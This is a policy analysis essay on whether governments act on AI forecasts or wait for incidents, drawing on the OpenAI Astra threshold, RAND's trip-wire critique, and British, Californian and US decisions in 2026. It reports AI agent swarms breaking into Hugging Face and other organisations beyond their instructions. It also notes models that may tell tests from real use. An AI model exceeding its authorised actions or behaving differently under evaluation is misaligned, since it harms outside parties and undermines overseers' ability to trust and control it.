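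| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned training run also on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity |
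| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with the public version refusing advanced hacking requests |

OpenAI gave most of these dates in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Reuters reported the first date. The company gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities.

OpenAI's case is better evidence for thresholds than Anthropic's reversal, because OpenAI acted before it was sure the threshold had been crossed, interrupted valuable work, and limited what it released. Releasing Astra two days after the declaration was not in itself a breach, since an if-then commitment allows a release once the safeguards are ready.

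The framework may deserve only part of the credit, though. OpenAI's own agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, which gave it reason to pause regardless of its framework. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was also going to rewrite its safety rules. The company had written the threshold, judged when Astra had reached it and decided which safeguards were enough, and few governments would buy drought cover from an insurer with that much control over the terms.

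Seven months is also very little time for a government to act. New York's law on advanced models takes effect 22 months after it was introduced. At that pace, if a legislature had waited for a model to reach High before starting, its law would have taken effect more than a year after a model reached Critical.

### RAND's case against trip wires

Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to treat AI milestones as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations, outgrown tests meant to last for years and attracted users quickly, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people dispute its significance once a model crosses it, and that the right response depends on unforeseen circumstances. For instance, a model that finds software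 flaws might help defenders more than attackers.

Past AI milestones are weaker evidence than they look because, like the Somali warnings of 2010, they had no agreed response attached. No government had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar examination, for example. These milestones show that people easily ignore a threshold when nobody has agreed what should follow, but they don't show whether a binding threshold would have worked.

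Sarma and colleagues also recommend that governments reconsider plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers only start a review and leave the response open. That avoids committing a government to a bad policy, but it also lets officials review the evidence and do nothing, which is how the delay in Somalia happened.

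A government could commit in advance to a procedure instead of a policy. Once an agreed indicator passed its threshold, the ministry might have 30 days to publish a decision. If it missed the deadline, a modest measure such as compulsory outside testing would take effect. Officials could still choose to do less, but they would have to say so publicly, and delay would no longer be the easiest option.

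Their own triggers also show how hard it is to word a trigger precisely. If AI writes 80% of a company's code but chooses 10% of its experiments, people could reasonably disagree about whether AI has automated more than half of the research.

### How AI differs from drought

A meteorologist can test a drought trigger against past seasons, but there are hardly any past cases of AI systems that could run a large cyberattack alone. So although a government can count how often an AI trigger goes off, it can't yet estimate how many dangerous models the trigger would miss.

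The Bangladeshi trigger also used a river height in metres, which nobody disputed. A model's time horizon depends on the success rate chosen, so the same model could set off a four-hour trigger at 50% but not at a much higher rate. Unlike measuring a river, testing a model may also change how it behaves, because some models can tell a test from real use.

A developer that would have to delay a product if a trigger activated has good reason to argue that the test exaggerated its model's abilities, while its rivals may argue that the test understated them. The developer could also aim for a score just below the threshold.

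Famine declarations raise a similar problem. In 2022 many aid agencies working in Somalia called for one because they expected it to bring money. The Feinstein International Center opposed lowering the threshold for a declaration, since donors could then no longer tell the worst crises from the rest. The famine system addresses this partly by having independent experts review any finding of famine, and partly by allowing a finding of "famine likely" when the evidence meets two of its three thresholds and is missing for the third. AI regulators could similarly have outside evaluators judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, and could make "cannot rule out" a formal finding with its own, milder response.

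These problems are much smaller for triggers based on the economy. Since 1970, American law has extended unemployment benefits automatically in states where claims rise far enough. One version applies when at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits and that share is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years. State agencies count the claims routinely, so an AI company has no say in the result.

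A similar rule could open enrolment in the labour official's retraining programme. But she would still need to find out whether AI or an ordinary recession had caused the layoffs before deciding what to teach.

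## Whether governments have acted on AI forecasts or waited for events

Governments have agreed on very few triggers for acting on AI, so they have mostly had to decide each time whether a forecast was reason enough to act. For each decision between 2016 and December 2026, one can ask what forecasters had said, which officials heard it, what those officials decided, whether any document connects the forecast to the decision, and whether something had just gone wrong. The last question matters because an official can have a forecast for two years and act on it the week after an attack, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecast or the attack prompted her decision.

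### Decisions before ChatGPT

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a committee of officials from across the government. The committee agreed with private-sector experts, who expected general AI to be at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

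The officials accepted the forecast that most experts gave them and used it to decide how much attention superintelligence should get, so they were not simply ignoring a warning. They also argued that the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, an argument that didn't depend on when superintelligence might arrive.

As an early warning, the committee proposed that a group of officials watch for milestones in AI and report to senior members of the administration, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was likely to come soon. This would have been an easy way to find out that the forecast was failing, but the administration left office three months later. The committee's forecast of "at least decades" can't be proved right before 2036. If the Metaculus median of October 2032 is correct, the committee's forecast will have failed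 after 16 years.

The Biden administration took a much bigger step in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI. It did so almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, and no AI incident had prompted the decision. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as computing. He was predicting that these technologies would matter greatly to national power, but he did not say when.

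So governments can act on AI before events force them to. But the reasons officials published were mostly China's weapons programmes, military modernisation and human rights abuses, and these officials would have wanted to stay ahead of China whatever AI forecasters said. Officials may find it easier to act on a forecast that supports something they already want.

### The British institute of 2023

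The British government's decisions in 2023 followed one another quickly:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 24 April | British ministers announce £100 million for an AI taskforce |
| 30 May | Hundreds of researchers and company leaders sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 7 June | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announces a summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
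| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

The Statement on AI Risk called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability, so it was barely a forecast. It appeared five weeks after ministers announced the taskforce, which they had presented partly as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI. By November they had turned the taskforce into an institute for testing dangerous models. That change of purpose is better evidence of the statement's influence than the taskforce's funding, which ministers had promised before the statement appeared.

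Sunak also quoted the statement when he announced the institute. He said that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, but that the consequences of losing control would be so serious that governments should look into the risk anyway. This is the cost-loss rule with a very large loss and an unknown probability. The government's discussion paper for the summit also cited Epoch AI's research on AI trends, and the warnings probably influenced officials.

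No AI disaster had happened by then, but ministers could try GPT-4 for themselves, and that may have persuaded them more than the statement did. A demonstration like this falls somewhere between a forecast and an incident, since it shows what a system can do before it has harmed anyone.

Something similar seems to have happened in Washington. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that President Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard about voice cloning. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, which Reed said gave the president plenty more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. A study of only the forecasts sent to the White House would miss the film as a possible influence.

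### California's veto and the law that followed

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

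Newsom did not define that phrase. It presumably means an evidence-based study of where AI capabilities are going, so he was in effect asking for a better forecast. He also predicted that smaller, more specialised models might become just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. This was plausible, but he offered no trajectory analysis to support it. He also had other reasons for a veto, because OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress from his own party had opposed the bill.

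Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they finished in June 2025, argued that lawmakers should take account of harms that nobody has yet observed. As an example, it said that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. It also said that evidence had grown since the March draft that AI could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and that people could lose control of AI.

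On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Legislators cited the experts' work in the text of the law. Of the cases in the record, this one has the most complete documentation linking expert work to a law, and no AI disaster occurred between the two.

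But the experts mainly recommended ways for the state to learn more, and gave no timetable for what AI would be able to do. SB 53 is likewise mainly a law about information. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, then signed a bill that would help produce it. That is a sensible response to an uncertain forecast if there is time to use the information. SB 53 also cost companies much less than SB 1047 would have, so both decisions could reflect what the industry was willing to accept.

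### Forecasts as a reason to go faster

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and compared this to the Manhattan Project. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI as its first recommendation.

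The resemblance is striking, but it proves little because many people were comparing AI to the atomic bomb in 2024 and the commission's recommendation contained no date for AGI. The commissioners also gave little evidence that China was racing to build it. They had long wanted the United States to compete harder with China in many technologies, and may have adopted AGI as one more reason to do so. Congress did not create the programme. A year after the recommendation, President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is a plan to use AI for science in government laboratories.

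JD Vance's remarks about *AI 2027* show that a policymaker can read a forecast and be little affected by it. When he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it, Douthat asked whether the government could slow AI down if it had to. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. He understood at least part of the scenario, in which a race with China pushes both countries to take risks, but he treated the race as a reason not to stop. In July the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

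David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, rejected such forecasts the next month. He wrote online that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because they had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading companies' models had stayed close together. This was a fair point about 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later accepted that they had expected too large a lead. His argument was much weaker as a prediction about 2026, since *AI 2027* placed the rapid self-improvement later.

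People who expected AGI soon agreed that governments should act quickly, but their forecast did not determine which policy they favored. Some wanted a national race, some wanted a moratorium, and others wanted something in between.

### The attacks of July 2026

The order of events is easiest to see in the second half of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
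| About the end of July | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies sign a letter on pacing | Warning |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations | Incident |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress | Warning |
| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Decision |
| 29 September | Six technology executives sign an accord with Trump | Decision |
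| November | Britain's cyber agency warns of an AI-powered attack on infrastructure | Forecast |
| Late November | Hackers attack Britain's work and pensions ministry | Incident |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announces new AI measures | Decision |

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development". They signed the request after the attack on Hugging Face, but it concerned a future danger, AI systems that do most of the work of building their successors.

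Lifland and colleagues admit that they wrote their proposals for American regulation in "the better part of a week". They had just published a plan for an international agreement, in which serious domestic rules came later. So even people who had spent years forecasting rapid progress had no polished domestic policy ready when an incident made such a policy more likely to pass, which is roughly what Leicht had complained about.

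In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited both a trend and an incident as reasons for slowing down. The trend was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The incident was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

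His essay relied on both the attack and the forecast. He accepted that the attack had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage, so it would not by itself justify slowing a whole industry. But the forecast of more capable models would have been easier to dismiss if nobody had seen a swarm attack a target it had not been told to attack. A minister who acted after reading the essay could honestly cite either the attack or the forecast as the reason.

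Amodei also defended waiting until then. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. This is a good reason for scientists to have waited, but governments could still have used those three years to hire evaluators and write laws. That work takes a long time and doesn't require a powerful model.

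Daniel Kokotajlo used the attack in a similar way before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He added that the swarm had about a thousand members and that companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He had reached the vice-president in 2025 with a story, but by the autumn of 2026 senators were asking him to explain a real example.

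### What Washington decided

Trump and the six executives signed their accord 17 days after Amodei's essay. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord did not rule out regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his earlier proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with the same access as its staff.

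Two months of incidents preceded both the essay and the accord, so the timing does not establish that the essay influenced the accord. Trump posted that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He thus rejected the general case for controls shortly before signing a document that contained some. The auditors also suited companies that wanted to show they were responding without a law.

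His administration may be stricter than his posts suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December its Super Intelligence Force had given leading developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a Democratic senator's plan to license advanced models before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. A search for forecasts in presidential statements would miss both.

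The agreement with China is also ambiguous. Axios reported in September that the two countries would have a channel to be used after AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, which neither country has. Amodei praised the channel, but that doesn't show that his warnings or anyone else's led to it.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for AI laws on problems people could already see. The laws would protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. By December three bills proposed a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest to be the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI improves and require human oversight of AI research, which they think would allow a ban on fully automated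 research.

That part of the draft depends on a forecast, because no company has fully automated its research. Another part would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders, which closely fits the Hugging Face attack. The draft shows that legislators had taken in arguments from both forecasts and events between March and December, but not which kind had persuaded them. Associated Press reports that their sense of urgency also grew after hearings on Nvidia's chips and China, a scandal that was neither a forecast nor an AI incident.

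Some members of Congress cite forecasters by name. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, warned late in the year that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton in arguing for action, while Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress couldn't wait until 2027. Sanders and another congressman have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Hinton's deadline gives them a strong reason to hurry, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a permanent ban is better than a limit on speed.

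### Proposals against automated AI research

California went further than Congress. Late in 2026 Newsom published recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for such rules, describes them approvingly in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would have to prepare tested shutdown plans, admit state-licensed evaluators, and report most incidents within two days instead of 15. They would also have to report how much of their computing power they devote to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share.

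When the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the plan, he left out the cap, which is the part that depends most on a forecast. He named safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and the power to order a shutdown. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees a similar split in Congress. He thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" could win large majorities from both parties, but that a strong general law would be hard to pass over Trump's veto. Even with 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need 40 more representatives and 11 more senators to override it.

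Measures against a repeat of the summer's attacks therefore seem to be doing better than measures against something forecasters expect. This fits the view that legislators wait for events, but resistance from companies could also explain it. A duty to report incidents gives a company some extra paperwork, while a cap on automated research could make it lose its lead over a competitor. Companies would probably resist the cap harder even if automated research had already caused an accident.

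Legislators have proposed rules that make sense only if they believe the forecasts, but the rules would take effect too late if the forecasts are right. Wiblin says that fully automated AI research might begin as early as the summer of 2027, while a Californian law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it apply at once, but only with two-thirds of the votes in both houses. A special session would need only a simple majority, but the law would then take effect about three months after the session ended. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so the middle of 2028 is the earliest realistic date.

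Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, also proposes a limit on self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every four months, a 90-day wait would stretch that to about seven. If AI cut the four months to one, the generations would still be at least four months apart, so the rule would matter more as progress sped up. (The four months and the one month are invented.)

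### Burnham's decisions in November 2026

Britain is the best recent test, because its government published more of what the prime minister had heard. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the *Financial Times* as saying that AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office in July. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that earlier in November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Hackers then forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

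On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The next day the directors of the AI Security Institute set out their concerns to him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). On Monday he quoted them to a committee of MPs. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

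The directors thought that progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. They relied partly on company figures. At the start of the year, OpenAI's average researcher oversaw AI agents doing about half a working day's worth of work each day, and this had grown to nearly six working days' worth. The directors also gave reasons for doubt, including shortages of computing power and data, and noted that many of the figures were the companies' own estimates. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day, likewise says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

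Burnham had then received a forecast, quoted its uncertainty correctly and published the letter. His decisions appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and most of them can be matched to either the attack or the warning:

| Decision | Likely prompt |
|---|---|
| Urgent investigation of the attack | The attack |
| Review of every department's cyber defences | The attack |
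| Amendment to consider putting government services under new cyber rules | The attack |
| Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | Both |
| "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, for the G20 in 2027 | The warning |
| New international standards for discussion | The warning |
| Passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Neither, since ministers introduced it in November 2025 |

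The decisions that followed the attack assign specific jobs to named people, while those that followed the warning are mostly plans to talk. None is a law binding the developers of advanced models. Burnham may have taken the attack more seriously, but he also has far more control over his own departments' computers than over companies in California. A committee and an international agreement may be the most that a British prime minister could start within a week.

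Burnham's office presented the bill alongside the attack, although ministers had chosen it a year earlier. The bill may be a good response to such attacks, but anyone who cites only the announcement could wrongly suggest that the attack led to it.

Burnham also said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". *AI 2027* had forecast even faster progress for 2025. His remark suggests either that such forecasts had not reached him or that he found it convenient to say nobody had seen this coming, as he might if he had ignored a warning.

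Even the dates in November are hard to interpret. The letter came after the attack but drew on three years of research at the institute, so the forecast did not originate with the attack. The attack could still have led Burnham to ask for the letter. His appearance before the committee could also explain the timing, since an official preparing him for questions about AI would want something in writing by Monday. Tom Ough, one of the commentators quoted by The Week, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

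### Preparation or justification

One of the two main readings of this record is that forecasts prompt preparation and events then make action possible. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policies change when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment come together, and that a crisis can provide the moment. On this reading, people who take forecasts seriously would have most of their influence before the crisis, by writing proposals and setting up institutions.

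The British institute is the best evidence that acting on forecasts prepares governments for later events. Sunak founded it in 2023 because of dangers that were mostly still in the future, and three years later its directors could brief Burnham on the evidence within a day or two of a serious attack. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Britain was also spending about eight times as much on its institute as the United States was on its equivalent. California had passed its 15-day reporting rule before the summer's attacks, so it could tighten an existing rule instead of writing a new one.

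But governments had not prepared very well. The proposals to limit self-improvement mostly appeared after July 2026, and security agencies would have responded to the attacks even if nobody had forecast AGI. Showing that forecasts mattered would require a comparison with a country that suffered similar attacks but had not built an institute or passed a reporting law. The United States comes close, but its politics differ from Britain's in too many other ways.

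On the second reading, officials use forecasts to justify what they already wanted to do, which Landry and colleagues would call symbolic use. The China commission fits this well. So does Vance, who found in *AI 2027* a reason for the policy his administration already had. Amodei's proposals would extend to his competitors several steps that Anthropic had already taken, so he has an interest in them whether or not his forecast is right. (Anthropic also says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is an expensive thing to do for appearances.)

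The second reading fits Burnham badly. He had shown little interest in AI before the autumn, so he had no established policy on superintelligence for the letter to justify. He did need to show that he was in control after an attack on his government, and a warning from respected scientists helped him do that. But if he had only wanted to look competent, he could have stopped at the cyber review. Instead he put human control of AI at the top of the G20's agenda, which committed him to a difficult negotiation.

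The first reading probably explains more in Britain and California, and the second more in US policy towards China. Both can also be true of one decision. For example, Newsom may have believed the experts about the dangers of AI and signed the weaker law because companies could accept it.

### What public documents leave out

Citations are a biased measure of what led officials to act. Officials can defend a policy in public much more easily by citing an attack than by citing a forecast, because everyone can see that the attack happened. An official who acted mainly on a forecast therefore has good reason to mention an attack, and a count of citations would understate forecasters' influence. Citations can also overstate that influence, because officials who have already decided may add a famous scientist's warning to a speech.

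Most of the missing documents were written before the decision. The public can read the letter to Burnham but does not know what he asked Amodei and Hassabis to predict, or which options his staff gave him. Nobody outside the White House knows what companies told Trump before the accord, or what classified briefings about AI in China contained. Earlier drafts would help most. An October draft of the cabinet committee's duties, for example, would rule out the attack as the cause.

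Some of these papers will become available. Under American law, people can ask to see many of a president's records five years after he leaves office, though he can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12. The advice behind the 2016 report could be open by January 2029. In Britain, officials' advice to Burnham will normally stay closed for 20 years, until about 2046. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey thought there was a roughly even chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by then.
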